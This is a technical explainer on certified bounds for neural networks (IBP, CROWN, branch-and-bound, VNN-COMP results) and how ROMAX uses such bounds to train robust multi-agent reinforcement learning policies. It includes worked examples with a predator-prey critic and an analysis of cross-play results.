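CROWN is usually tighter than IBP, but not always. For neuron 3 alone, IBP gives a lower bound of 0, while the line with slope 1 gives −0.5. IBP can be much tighter on networks trained to have good IBP bounds. Zhang and colleagues trained small image classifiers with IBP and then measured the verified error, the share of test images for which a method could not prove the classification correct. For handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the verified error was 5.83% with IBP and 7.05% with CROWN. At 0.4, it was 16.76% with IBP and 99.57% with CROWN. Both bounds are always valid, so a verifier can compute both and keep the higher one.

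*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extends the backward pass from simple layered networks to any network that can be drawn as a graph of operations, and proves that the resulting bounds are valid. The paper's software, auto_LiRPA, derives the bounds automatically, much as deep-learning libraries derive gradients. Sun and colleagues state the relaxation as a linear programme, but their training program uses auto_LiRPA to compute the bounds by propagation.

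### Ranges for the hidden layers

CROWN needs the input range of every unstable neuron to draw its chord. In the first hidden layer, these ranges follow from the perturbation set. For deeper layers, full CROWN runs a separate backward pass from every neuron. CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, computes all the hidden ranges in one forward pass of IBP and runs only one backward pass, from the output.

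The example critic has a single hidden layer, so CROWN-IBP gives the same −0.5 as CROWN. The two methods differ once another layer is added. Suppose the critic's output is $-\mathrm{relu}(Q(b))$, where $Q$ is now the input of a neuron in a second hidden layer. The true minimum is then −1.25, since the maximum of $Q$ is 1.25.

For the range of $Q$, IBP gives −3 to 3.5, where the upper limit is $2 - 0 - 0 + 1.5$. CROWN gives −0.5 as the lower limit. For the upper limit it uses $h_2 \ge 0$ and the chord $h_3 \le 0.75(b+1)$:

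$$Q(b) \le 2 - 1.5(b+1) + 0.75(b+1) = 1.25 - 0.75b \le 2$$

The two methods then draw different chords over the new neuron. With the IBP range, the chord is $3.5(Q+3)/6.5$, which equals 2.69 at $Q=2$. With the CROWN range, the chord is $2(Q+0.5)/2.5$, which equals 2 at $Q=2$. The proved lower bounds are −2.69 for CROWN-IBP and −2 for CROWN, while IBP alone gives −3.5. With the true range of $Q$, from 0 to 1.25, the new neuron would be stable and would add no error.

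### Choosing better slopes

CROWN's rule for the slope is only a rule of thumb, and every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. The verifier can therefore treat the slopes as adjustable and look for the ones that give the highest bound. For the example critic, the line $(\alpha-0.5)b - 0.5 + 0.5\alpha$ is lowest at one end of the range of $b$, where its value is

$$L(\alpha) = -0.5 + 0.5\alpha - |\alpha - 0.5|$$

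| Slope $\alpha$ | Line | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-0.5b-0.5$ | −1 |
| 0.5 | $-0.25$ | −0.25 |
| 1 | $0.5b$ | −0.5 |

The best slope is 0.5. It makes the line flat, so both ends of the range give the same value, and the bound is −0.25. The linear programme gave the same bound because, with the hidden ranges held fixed, choosing the best slopes is another way of solving that programme.

The usual way to find good slopes is gradient ascent. If it stops too early, the lower bound could have been higher, but it is still proved. The same kind of search failed on the opponents' actions because stopping too early there gives a value above the true minimum, which makes the agent look safer than it is.

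### Splitting the problem until the answer is exact

No choice of slopes gives a bound above −0.25, because the remaining error comes from the triangles. Branch-and-bound removes triangles by splitting the perturbation set. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and divides the set into a part where the neuron's input is at least 0 and a part where it is at most 0. The neuron is linear within each part, so it needs no triangle. The verifier then computes a bound for each part, and the lower of the two holds for the whole set.

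Neurons 2 and 3 of the example both bend at $b=-0.5$. On the left of that point neuron 2 is active and neuron 3 is inactive:

$$Q(b) = 2 - 1.5(b+1) - 4(-b-0.5) + 0 = 2.5 + 2.5b,\qquad \text{lowest at } b=-1:\ 2.5-2.5 = 0$$

On the right neuron 2 is inactive and neuron 3 is active:

$$Q(b) = 2 - 1.5(b+1) - 0 + (b+0.5) = 1 - 0.5b,\qquad \text{lowest at } b=1:\ 1-0.5 = 0.5$$

The smaller of the two is 0, the exact minimum. Unlike the earlier bounds, this one also comes with an opponent action that attains it, the hard push to the left that gradient search missed.

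Splitting helps less when the bound in each part is loose. IBP on the same two halves gives $2 - 1.5\times0.5 - 4\times0.5 + 0 = -0.75$ on the left and $2 - 1.5\times2 - 0 + 0 = -1$ on the right. The overall bound rises from −3 to −1, and IBP would need many more splits to approach 0.

The improvement also depends on which neuron the verifier splits. Suppose it splits on neuron 3 and keeps the old chord for neuron 2. The bound is then $-0.5-0.5b$ on the left and $0.5b$ on the right. Both reach −0.25 at the dividing point, so the split does not improve the lower bound. Splitting on neuron 2 gives exactly 0, because its chord caused all the looseness at that point. In a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, repeated poor choices can use up the available time.

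Most users want to know whether the critic stays above a required value, which the verifier can usually determine without splitting every unstable neuron. Once the lower bound in one part exceeds the required value, the verifier drops that part and continues with the others. For example, if the required value for the prey is −0.1, the verifier can drop the right half immediately. The process always ends because there are finitely many neurons, but in the worst case it must check $2^n$ parts for $n$ unstable neurons.

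Information from a finished part can also help elsewhere. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, give every unstable neuron a switch $s_j$, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. With switches restricted to 0 and 1, the problem is exact. If they may take any value in between, it becomes the triangle relaxation again. (In the example, the relaxed minimum has neuron 2 three-quarters switched on.) Now suppose the verifier has shown that the requirement holds whenever neurons A and B are both inactive. Any violation must then have at least one of them active, so the verifier can add the constraint

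$$s_A + s_B \ge 1$$

to every part that is still open. Such a constraint is called a cutting plane, because it cuts false combinations out of the relaxed problem.

A cut like this does little at first in the search that produced it, because the other parts of the search already have A or B fixed as active and so satisfy it automatically. Zhou and colleagues' method, BICCOS, therefore checks whether the proof still holds with fewer neurons fixed. If fixing only A as inactive is enough, the cut becomes $s_A\ge1$, which is stronger and applies more widely. BICCOS also begins with several shallow searches that split on different neurons, so that cuts from one can tighten the others.

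### What is special about a critic

Most of these methods were developed for image classifiers, and a critic is in some ways easier to bound. A classifier has one output for each class, so proving that its answer won't change requires a bound on the correct class's lead over every other class, which means 99 bounds for 100 classes. A critic has one output, so the final backward pass needs only one row of coefficients.

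The perturbation also touches fewer inputs. In an image, every pixel may change. In tag, 67 of the critic's 82 inputs stay fixed, and they enter the first layer only as constants:

$$z^{(1)} = W_{-i}\,a_{-i} + \underbrace{W_o\,o + W_i\,a_i + c}_{\text{constant}}$$

Xu and colleagues handle fixed inputs by giving each input its own set of possible values, which for a fixed input contains a single value. In effect, the verifier has to bound the critic as a function of 15 numbers. The function's constants change with every recorded position, so a neuron that is unstable in one position may be stable in the next.

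A loose bound is also a bigger problem for a critic than for a classifier. A classifier's bound only has to be positive, so if the correct class is guaranteed to lead by 0.2, it hardly matters that the true worst-case lead is 3. With a critic, someone may want to know how low the value can go, or to train the policy to raise it, and then the relaxation gap is an error of the same size in the answer.

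### What makes the gap larger

The gap depends first of all on how far the opponents may deviate. In the example, let the predator's push range from −ε to ε:

| ε | True minimum | IBP | CROWN, usual slope | CROWN, best slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | −1.625 | 0.375 | 0.417 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Up to ε = 0.5, all three neurons are stable and CROWN is exact. IBP still has a gap there because it treats neurons 1 and 3 as independent. At ε = 0.1, it computes $2 - 1.5\times1.1 - 0 + 0.4 = 0.75$. Beyond ε = 0.5, the range contains the bend, so CROWN has a gap too. At ε = 0.75, the chord of neuron 2 is $(0.75-b)/6$, and using slope 1 gives CROWN the line $0.5+b/6$.

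The error of a single chord is greatest at $z=0$, where it equals

$$\frac{u\,|l|}{u+|l|}$$

For neuron 2 at ε = 1 this is $0.5\times1.5/2 = 0.375$, and the weight of −4 turns it into an error of 1.5 in the critic's value. If a neuron's range is symmetric, from $-r$ to $r$, its error is $r/2$. Larger deviations therefore make more neurons unstable and increase the error of those that were already unstable.

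Width adds to the gap because each unstable neuron contributes its own error. In a network with one hidden layer, the gap is at most the sum of these errors, each multiplied by the absolute value of the neuron's output weight. In practice the gap is smaller, since the errors don't all peak at the same input. A wide layer with small weights can have a smaller gap than a narrow one with large weights, so the number of neurons alone isn't a reliable guide to the size of the gap.

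Depth is especially bad for IBP. Take two numbers $x$ and $y$, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and difference, and the next recovers the originals:

$$s = x+y,\quad d = x-y,\qquad\text{then}\qquad x = \frac{s+d}{2},\quad y = \frac{s-d}{2}$$

IBP bounds $s$ and $d$ between −2 and 2, and therefore bounds $x$ between −2 and 2 as well. The layers leave $x$ unchanged, but its computed range has doubled. After ten such layers the range is 32 times too wide. CROWN multiplies the layers together before taking any minimum, so they cancel and the bounds are exact. But CROWN also loses accuracy with depth when neurons are unstable, as in the deeper critic above. An error in one layer widens the ranges in the next, which causes more neurons there to be classed as unstable and lengthens their chords.

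The number of opponents matters because each one brings more free inputs. If $p$ is infinity, the half-width of a first-layer neuron's range is

$$\varepsilon\sum_{j}|W_{kj}|$$

where $j$ runs over all the opponents' action numbers. With weights of similar size, six predators would produce ranges twice as wide as three. If all opponents share one budget ($p=2$), the half-width grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, so that doubling the predators would widen the ranges by about 41%.

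As a rough illustration, consider again a critic that is the sum of 15 functions like the example, one for each free input. Its true minimum is 0. Without any search over actions, IBP would prove a lower bound of −45, CROWN −7.5, and CROWN with the best slopes −3.75. The last bound would be enough to prove that the critic's value is at least −4 without splitting, but to prove that it is at least 0, the verifier would have to split the problem, possibly into as many as $2^{15}=32{,}768$ parts.

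Training also affects the gap between the critic's true minimum and its proved lower bound. In certified training of classifiers, the loss includes the bounds, so the network learns to have tight ones. Sun and colleagues train the critic to fit a target, using a loss that doesn't reward a small gap. They acknowledge that the gap might be big, especially early in training, but don't report its size.

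### Where the tools stand in 2026

The best evidence of what verifiers can handle comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition. Its organisers run every tool on the same networks, on hardware of equal cost and with a time limit for each question. A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

α,β-CROWN, a tool built mainly at the University of Illinois, won the 2025 competition. It combines CROWN with optimised slopes, branch-and-bound and cutting-plane methods such as BICCOS. When the organisers allowed for small rounding differences, it scored 1,600 points, the maximum on the 16 main benchmarks, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,360 and PyRAT with 1,219. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools seem to be converging on the same method, which is linear bound propagation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search.

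α,β-CROWN also won in 2026, against twelve other tools, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Second place went to a newcomer, Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University produced in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. PyRAT was third and NeuralSAT fourth. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple tries a gradient attack and then CROWN with and without optimised slopes, but never splits. It finished ninth.

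The benchmarks range from a controller with 275 weights to an image classifier with 138 million. Size alone is a poor predictor of difficulty. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about the largest classifier, some of which allowed only a few pixels to change, but only 64.5% of the questions about two classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights and 62.5% of those about two small vision transformers with around 70,000. The last two sets exclude questions that plain CROWN could answer, so these percentages understate the tools' performance on ordinary questions.

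Cutting planes have brought modest gains on the hard cases. For the same pair of mid-sized classifiers, Zhou and colleagues proved 125 of 200 properties with BICCOS and 119 without cuts. Attacks had ruled out all but 168, so up to 43 true properties may remain unproved. On one smaller classifier trained against attacks, cuts raised the verified share from 47.5% to 54.5%, out of a possible 65% at most.

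Exact answers can also be hard to compute for networks trained to be verifiable. A new benchmark for 2026 uses classifiers from recent certified training. Its proposer, Konstantin Kaulen, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 verification queries about these classifiers, and 2,994 were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

A proof also depends on the correctness of the software that produces it. One of the 2025 benchmarks consists entirely of networks with hidden counterexamples, so any "verified" answer is wrong. Out of 50 questions, NeuralSAT gave 12 such answers and CORA, another tool, gave 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team had proposed the benchmark. Because of rounding, the same input can also violate a requirement on one machine and satisfy it on another. The 2026 rules tolerate differences of up to 0.0001 in the output, which is negligible for a critic whose values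 run to several points, unless the required value is almost exactly equal to the bound.

Neither year's benchmarks include a multi-agent critic. The nearest relatives come from control and aviation:

| Benchmark | What the network computes | Free inputs | Weights | Solved by α,β-CROWN in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | Whether a control system stays safe | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Whether a flying robot's controller is stable | 6 | 275 | 80 of 80 |
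| ACAS Xu | Scores for five collision-avoidance turns | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | Whether a sentence belongs to a given class | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |

ACAS Xu is closest in meaning, because its outputs rate an aircraft's possible actions in the presence of another aircraft. But its free inputs describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, not the other pilot's next action. safeNLP is closest in shape. Its networks have one layer of 128 ReLU neurons and 30 free inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved every instance within the 20-second limit. A critic for tag with two layers of 64 neurons would also have 128 neurons, with about 9,500 weights and only 15 free inputs.

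This suggests that today's verifiers could often decide exactly whether such a critic stays above a required value for one position in the game. The evidence is only suggestive because a second layer makes the problem harder, and the safeNLP networks were trained to resist attacks, while a critic usually is not.

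## How is the bound used to train a policy?

ROMAX, by Sun and colleagues, keeps MADDPG's training loop but adds the verification bound to both the target that the critic learns to match and the objective that the actor learns to maximize. In each, a weight κ between 0 and 1 sets how much the bound counts relative to the critic's ordinary output.

### One round of training

Training consists of games of 25 steps. At every step, the program does the following:

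1. It lets each agent take the action its policy chooses, plus some random noise so that the agent tries new things, and stores the result in the buffer.
2. For one agent, it draws 1,024 records from the buffer.
3. For each record, it computes a lower bound on the critic's output in the next position, and uses these bounds to update the critic.
4. It computes a second lower bound for each record, this time in the recorded position itself, and uses these to update the actor.
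5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for the other agents, it moves the slowly updated copies of the networks 1% of the way towards the current ones.

With four agents, one game of tag therefore takes 25 × 4 × 2 × 1,024 = 204,800 bounds.

Write $L_i(o,a_i)$ for the lower bound that the verifier proves on $Q_i(o,a_i,a_{-i})$ over the perturbation set. The critic's target is then

$$y = r_i + \gamma\Big[(1-\kappa)\,Q_i'(o',a_i',a_{-i}') + \kappa\,L_i'(o',a_i')\Big],\qquad a_j'=\mu_j'(o_j')$$

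where the primes again mark the slowly updated copies. The perturbation set is a ball around the actions that the copies of the opponents' policies choose in the next position.

In the earlier example, a predator has just hit the prey, the copy of the critic puts the next position at −4, and the verifier proves that the opponents cannot push this below −9. With $\gamma=0.95$ and $\kappa=0.5$, the target is

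$$-10 + 0.95\,(0.5\times(-4) + 0.5\times(-9)) \approx -16.2$$

MADDPG's target was −13.8. If the true minimum is −7.5, using it instead of the bound would give a target of about −15.5, so 0.7 points of the drop come from the relaxation gap and not from anything the predators could do.

The actor's objective mixes the same two quantities:

$$\max_{\theta_i}\ (1-\kappa)\,Q_i(o,a_i,a_{-i}) + \kappa\,L_i(o,a_i),\qquad a_i=\mu_i(o_i)$$

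The first term uses the opponents' recorded actions, which may be old, while the bound covers actions near those that their current policies would choose. To improve the actor, the program needs to know how both terms change with the agent's own action:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}J \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\,\nabla_{a_i}\big((1-\kappa)\,Q_i(o,a_i,a_{-i})+\kappa\,L_i(o,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

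The bound has a gradient too, because the verifier computes it from the network's weights and inputs by ordinary arithmetic. Xu and colleagues designed auto_LiRPA so that a program can use the gradients of its bounds to train a network.

The example critic shows what the extra gradient can add. Suppose the prey's own sideways push $a$ affects neuron 2, whose input becomes $-b-0.5-a$, so that pushing right protects the prey from a predator that pushes hard left. The prey currently has $a=0$, and the predator's expected push is $b=0$. Neuron 2 is inactive there, so a small change in $a$ doesn't change the critic's output, and MADDPG has no reason to adjust the prey's action. M3DDPG's search goes to $b=1$, where neuron 2 is inactive as well. But the IBP bound over the whole range of $b$ is

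$$L = 2 - 1.5\times2 - 4\,(0.5-a) + 0 = -3 + 4a$$

If the prey pushes 0.1 to the right, the true worst case rises from 0 to 0.4, and the bound also rises by 0.4. The bound is 3 points too low, but maximizing it still moves the prey in the correct direction because the relaxation gap stays the same when $a$ changes.

### Which bound the program computes

The linear programme in the main text of the ROMAX paper would give −0.25 for the original example critic. For the auto_LiRPA version that they ran, Sun and colleagues describe a mixture of two bounds that need less computation:

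$$L_i = \beta\,L_{i,\text{IBP}} + (1-\beta)\,L_{i,\text{CROWN-IBP}}$$

The weight β can change during training, but its listed minimum is 0.9, so at least nine-tenths of the mixture is IBP. For the example critic, β = 0.9 gives

$$0.9\times(-3) + 0.1\times(-0.5) = -2.75$$

An average of two lower bounds is still a lower bound, so the proof remains valid. But the average can't be higher than the better of the two, so it is a poor choice if the aim is a tight bound. Keeping the higher bound would give −0.5 with almost no extra computation, because CROWN-IBP has to run IBP through the hidden layers anyway.

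The mixture comes from Zhang and colleagues' work on image classifiers. (Their β is the weight on CROWN-IBP and their κ is the weight on the ordinary loss, so each symbol has the opposite meaning in ROMAX.) In most of their experiments, training begins with CROWN-IBP alone and gradually changes to IBP alone. They begin with CROWN-IBP because IBP's bounds are very loose at first, which makes training unstable. They end with IBP because linear relaxation seemed to restrict the network too much when the permitted changes were large. Both reasons apply to a network that learns from its own bounds. ROMAX's critic doesn't learn this way, so its training doesn't tighten the loose IBP bounds.

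The relaxation gap is much smaller when the perturbation set is small. At ε = 0.1, the mixture for the example critic is 0.77, which leaves a gap of 0.18.

### What maximising a lower bound guarantees

Sun and colleagues write that, because they maximise a lower bound, "the original inner objective is guaranteed to be maximized". The inner objective is the critic's true minimum over the perturbation set, and the claim is too strong. Consider two policies:

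| Policy | Proved lower bound | True worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A's worst case is twice as good as B's, but training on the bound favors B because the verifier bounds B more tightly.

What training on the bound does guarantee is that the worst case is at least as high as the bound, which for B means at least 0.4. It also limits how much better another policy could be. Suppose the gap is at most $g$ for every policy, and write $W$ for a policy's true worst case and $L$ for its bound. If training really finds the policy with the highest bound, then for any other policy

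$$W_{\text{chosen}} \ \ge\ L_{\text{chosen}} \ \ge\ L_{\text{other}} \ \ge\ W_{\text{other}} - g$$

The chosen policy is therefore at most $g$ worse than the best one. In the table, $g$ is 1 and the chosen policy is 0.5 worse than the best. In a game where a collision loses 10 points, this assurance is useful if $g$ is a few tenths of a point, but of very little use if $g$ is close to 10. Gradient ascent may also fail to find the policy with the highest bound.

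Training on M3DDPG's upper bounds can also lead to the wrong policy, as happened with the prey that dodged up instead of down, and it doesn't guarantee a minimum value for the resulting policy.

Zhang and colleagues make the same overstatement for classifiers, where the bound is an upper limit on a loss. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) claim only that minimising such a limit "usually" lowers the true loss. They also avoid the common name "certified defence" for this kind of training, because it can't provide certificates for inputs the network hasn't seen.

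When κ is below 1, training maximises a mixture of the critic's ordinary output and its lower bound. This mixture is not a lower bound, so even the guarantee for B doesn't apply to it. Maximising the mixture can also favour a policy with a lower bound. Suppose policy C has an ordinary value of 5 and a bound of 0, while policy D has an ordinary value of 3 and a bound of 1. With κ = 0.5, the mixture is 2.5 for C and 2 for D, so training favours C. Certifying the trained policy therefore requires computing the bound separately.

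### Why κ stays below 1

Sun and colleagues keep κ below 1 for stability, since the relaxation gap may be large, especially early in training. They don't report the value they used, which makes their results harder to interpret because the policy would learn mostly from ordinary values at κ = 0.1 and mostly from the bound at κ = 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues report that training classifiers purely on IBP bounds often diverges. They therefore start with the ordinary loss and gradually shift weight to the bound while enlarging the permitted changes to the image. Giving the bound more weight also tends to improve robustness but worsen ordinary performance. One classifier, trained entirely on the bounds, had a verified error of 66.9% and an ordinary error of 54.0% on small colour photographs with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. When the ordinary loss kept half the weight at the end of training,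 the verified error was 69.6% and the ordinary error 45.5%.

A gradual start helps in reinforcement learning too. In *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024) train simulated robots whose observations an adversary may disturb. One of their methods mixes a worst case, found by gradient search, with random disturbances. They slowly raise the weight on the worst case from 0, usually to 0.8 or 1, and find that training is stable on all four tasks.

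Another option is to adjust the weight automatically during training. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) also studies disturbed observations, and treats robustness as a constraint that the policy has to satisfy. The weight on such a constraint is called a Lagrange multiplier. A weight set by hand is the special case in which the multiplier never changes, whereas the paper's method updates it together with the policy. For ROMAX, this would mean setting a minimum value for the bound and adjusting κ during training to keep the bound from falling below it.

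### What κ does to the critic's meaning

When κ is above 0, the critic learns something other than the ordinary action-value. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) suggests how to interpret it. The targets in that paper also mix an ordinary value with a minimum, and the weight on the minimum is the probability that an attacker takes control at each step. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) defines a single-agent problem in the same way.

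In ROMAX, this means that at each later step, independently, the opponents follow their policies with probability 1 − κ and jointly take the worst actions in the perturbation set with probability κ. If κ = 0.5, the prey should expect the predators to take those worst actions at about half of all later steps. Only κ = 1 corresponds to opponents who take them at every step.

One of Klima and colleagues' experiments shows how the weight changes behaviour. Two agents steer a robot across a grid, one controlling vertical movement and the other horizontal. Each move loses 1 point, and stepping into a puddle loses 100 and sends the robot back to the start. As the assumed probability of attack rises, the agents learn a route that stays further from the puddles. Even a probability of 0.001 moves the route away from them without making it longer. Agents trained with a probability of 0.1 did better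 than ordinary learners in most tests with other attack rates, so the assumed probability doesn't have to be exactly right.

Klima and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to a single set of action-values for any fixed weight, and that this also holds in their two-agent version. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and an exact minimum. ROMAX replaces the minimum with a proved bound, so the relaxation gap lowers every target.

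The size of this effect can be derived. Let $Q_\kappa$ be the coin-toss value with exact minima. Suppose training settles on a critic $\tilde Q$ that matches its own targets exactly, and that the relaxation gap is never more than $g$. Let $D$ be the largest amount by which $\tilde Q$ is below $Q_\kappa$ anywhere. In the next position, the ordinary term of the target is then at most $D$ too low. The bound is at most $D+g$ too low, since it inherits the critic's error and adds the gap. After discounting,

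$$D \ \le\ \gamma\big[(1-\kappa)D + \kappa(D+g)\big] = \gamma D + \kappa\gamma g \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad D \ \le\ \frac{\kappa\gamma g}{1-\gamma}$$

If the gap is $g$ in every position, the critic is too low by exactly this amount. Sun and colleagues use $\gamma=0.99$, so with κ = 0.5 the critic can be too low by 49.5 times the gap. For the gap of 0.18 from the example critic at ε = 0.1, that is about 8.9 points, almost the penalty for a collision. Their formula for the target adds future value even at the end of the game. If a program stopped adding it after step 25, the error in the first step would be at most 1.9 points.

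A critic that is too low can harm the policy only if the size of its error varies, because the actor learns from differences between actions. Suppose two positions are equally dangerous for the prey, but more of the critic's neurons are unstable in one of them. The bound is lower there, and later training targets pass the difference back to earlier positions. The prey then learns to avoid that position because its bound is looser.

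This derivation assumes that training converges, which nobody has proved for ROMAX. Convergence proofs like Klima and colleagues' rely on similar action-values having similar minima. Verification bounds lack this property because two networks can compute the same function but have very different IBP bounds, as with the layers that add and subtract two numbers and then recover them. Sun and colleagues leave convergence analysis to future work.

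*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun et al., 2022) trains a separate critic for the worst case alongside the usual one, for a single agent whose observations an attacker can alter. A verifier bounds the output of the agent's policy network to find a set containing every action the attacker could trick the agent into taking, and the second critic's target uses the worst action in that set. Because the set may include actions the attacker could not actually cause, the second critic would give a lower bound on the true worst-case value if it learned its targets perfectly. With continuous actions, however, the method searches for the worst action by gradient descent, which can miss it. The two critics give a designer separate estimates of the agent's value in ordinary play and under attack. ROMAX's single critic gives neither, because even its ordinary output includes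 the coin tosses of all later steps.

### Training a network to have tight bounds

In certified training of classifiers, the verifier computes a guaranteed minimum for the correct class's lead over each other class, and training adjusts all the network's weights to raise these minimums. They can rise because the network becomes more robust or because the new weights let the verifier compute tighter bounds.

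ROMAX's critic is not trained to tighten the bound, because the bound appears only inside its target $y$, which is a fixed number during the update. Two critics that fit their targets equally well have the same loss, even if one has a gap of 0.1 and the other a gap of 10. The actor is trained on the bound, but it can only choose actions for which the bound is higher. Success in tightening the bounds of classifiers is therefore not evidence that ROMAX's bounds are tight.

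Oikarinen and colleagues had already trained value networks to have tight bounds in 2020. Their method, RADIAL, protects a single agent against small changes in its observations. One version computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of the action taken and penalises whichever is further from the target. If the target is 5 and the bounds are 3 and 6, the loss is $(5-3)^2=4$, even if the network's actual output is exactly 5. For actions the agent did not take, similar terms pull the bounds towards the network's own output.

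Another version worked better for agents that choose from a short list of actions. It penalises the network only when the upper limit for a worse action comes too close to the lower limit for the action taken. The score depends heavily on how much separation is required. In the video game *RoadRunner*, requiring half of the difference between the two action-values gave a score of 44,495 in ordinary play and 39,560 under an attack of 3/255 per pixel. Requiring three-quarters gave 4,870 in both cases, probably because the policy had become very simple. This version needs a separate output for every action, which a critic for continuous actions doesn't have.

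*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) names loose bounds as one of two respects in which RADIAL constrains the network more strongly, and reports that RADIAL's ordinary performance falls markedly when it trains against larger changes. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) uses IBP limits on action-values to train against radio jamming when the agent's information about its situation may be wrong. *BernBRS* (2026) trains the actor to have tight bounds by including in its loss the width of the range of actions that the policy might choose when its observations vary slightly. Its critic is an ordinary, unverified network. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains a controller together with a storage function, a network that plays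 a role similar to a critic's in proofs about disturbances, and then certifies the result with α,β-CROWN. None of these methods trains a centralised critic to have tight bounds over other agents' actions.

RADIAL's loss would not transfer directly to such a critic. It pulls both limits towards one target, which makes sense when an attacker tampers with an agent's observations, because the real situation stays the same. A predator's push changes the situation, and the example critic's output ranges from 0 to 1.25 depending on that push, so RADIAL's loss would train the critic to ignore it. A more suitable penalty would be the distance between the proved bound and the lowest value that an attack can find, because that distance can shrink to zero without making the critic ignore the opponents.

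## Do policies trained this way hold up better against unfamiliar opponents?

In Sun and colleagues' tests, ROMAX policies did better than MADDPG and M3DDPG policies against opponents they had not trained with. But the tests cover two small games and don't show that the proved bound caused the improvement. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) later compared methods on other tasks, where ROMAX did worse than a method that trains without any simulated adversary.

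### Cross-play in two games

One of the two games is tag, which Sun and colleagues call predator-prey. The other is physical deception, in which two cooperating agents and one adversary move around two landmarks. One landmark is the target, but the adversary doesn't know which. The pair earns more the closer either agent is to the target, and loses points when the adversary gets close to the target. The pair therefore does best by covering both landmarks so that the adversary can't tell which is the target.

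Sun and colleagues trained each method five times, from different random seeds. Every trained policy for one side then played every trained policy for the other. Each pairing of two methods thus covers 25 combinations of training runs, with ten episodes each, or 250 episodes. The prey's average reward per step, with its standard error, was:

| Predators trained with | MADDPG prey | M3DDPG prey | ROMAX prey |
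|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −0.550 ± 0.017 | −0.502 ± 0.053 | −0.406 ± 0.025 |
| M3DDPG | −0.718 ± 0.051 | −0.609 ± 0.060 | −0.290 ± 0.042 |
| ROMAX | −1.093 ± 0.037 | −0.936 ± 0.057 | −0.477 ± 0.026 |

ROMAX prey lost the least against all three kinds of predator, and ROMAX predators were the hardest on all three kinds of prey. (The rewards don't convert directly into collisions. MADDPG predators averaged −0.017 against MADDPG prey, which collisions alone could not produce, so this version of the game must also penalise predators for something.)

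To get one score per method, Sun and colleagues add up its average rewards against the three opposing methods, once for each side of the game, and then add the two sums:

| | MADDPG | M3DDPG | ROMAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, as predators | 0.174 | 0.514 | 1.120 |
| Predator-prey, as prey | −2.361 | −2.047 | −1.173 |
| **Combined** | **−2.187** | **−1.533** | **−0.053** |
| Physical deception, as adversary | −2.298 | −2.400 | −1.697 |
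| Physical deception, as the pair | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.892 |
| **Combined** | **−1.463** | **−1.552** | **−0.805** |

These totals are sums over three opposing methods, so a prey total of −1.173 means an average of about −0.39 per step. Sun and colleagues write that each policy faced the policies of all the other algorithms, but the totals also include matches against opponents trained with the same method. Leaving those matches out doesn't change the ranking of the methods in either game.

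The comparison is less fair if ROMAX never faces ROMAX opponents, which are the strongest. A cleaner check is to compare two methods against opponents trained by the third. Against M3DDPG predators, ROMAX prey scored −0.290 and MADDPG prey −0.718, a gap far larger than the errors. Against MADDPG prey, ROMAX predators also clearly outscored M3DDPG predators, by 0.560 ± 0.032 to 0.307 ± 0.043. Against MADDPG predators, ROMAX prey scored −0.406 and M3DDPG prey −0.502, a gap only about 1.6 times its standard error. Even that ratio may be too high. If Sun and colleagues treated all 250 episodes as independent, the errors are too small, because each side had only five trained policies.

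In physical deception, 0.601 of ROMAX's 0.658-point lead over MADDPG comes from the adversary's side. The totals for the cooperating pairs are nearly equal, but ROMAX pairs earned less against easy opponents and held up much better against hard ones. MADDPG pairs earned 0.482 per step against MADDPG adversaries and only 0.128 against ROMAX adversaries, while ROMAX pairs earned between 0.271 and 0.338 whoever the adversary was.

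All the opponents in these tests came from three closely related algorithms, so they covered only a narrow range of unfamiliar behaviour. *StarCraft+* (2025), a benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II, has algorithms play each other in pairs and against a mixture of several algorithms, because a fixed opponent gives too little variety. ROMAX's cross-play also swaps only the opposing side. Although ROMAX treats teammates as opponents too, no test replaces one of the three predators with an unfamiliar agent.

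### Opponents trained to exploit a fixed policy

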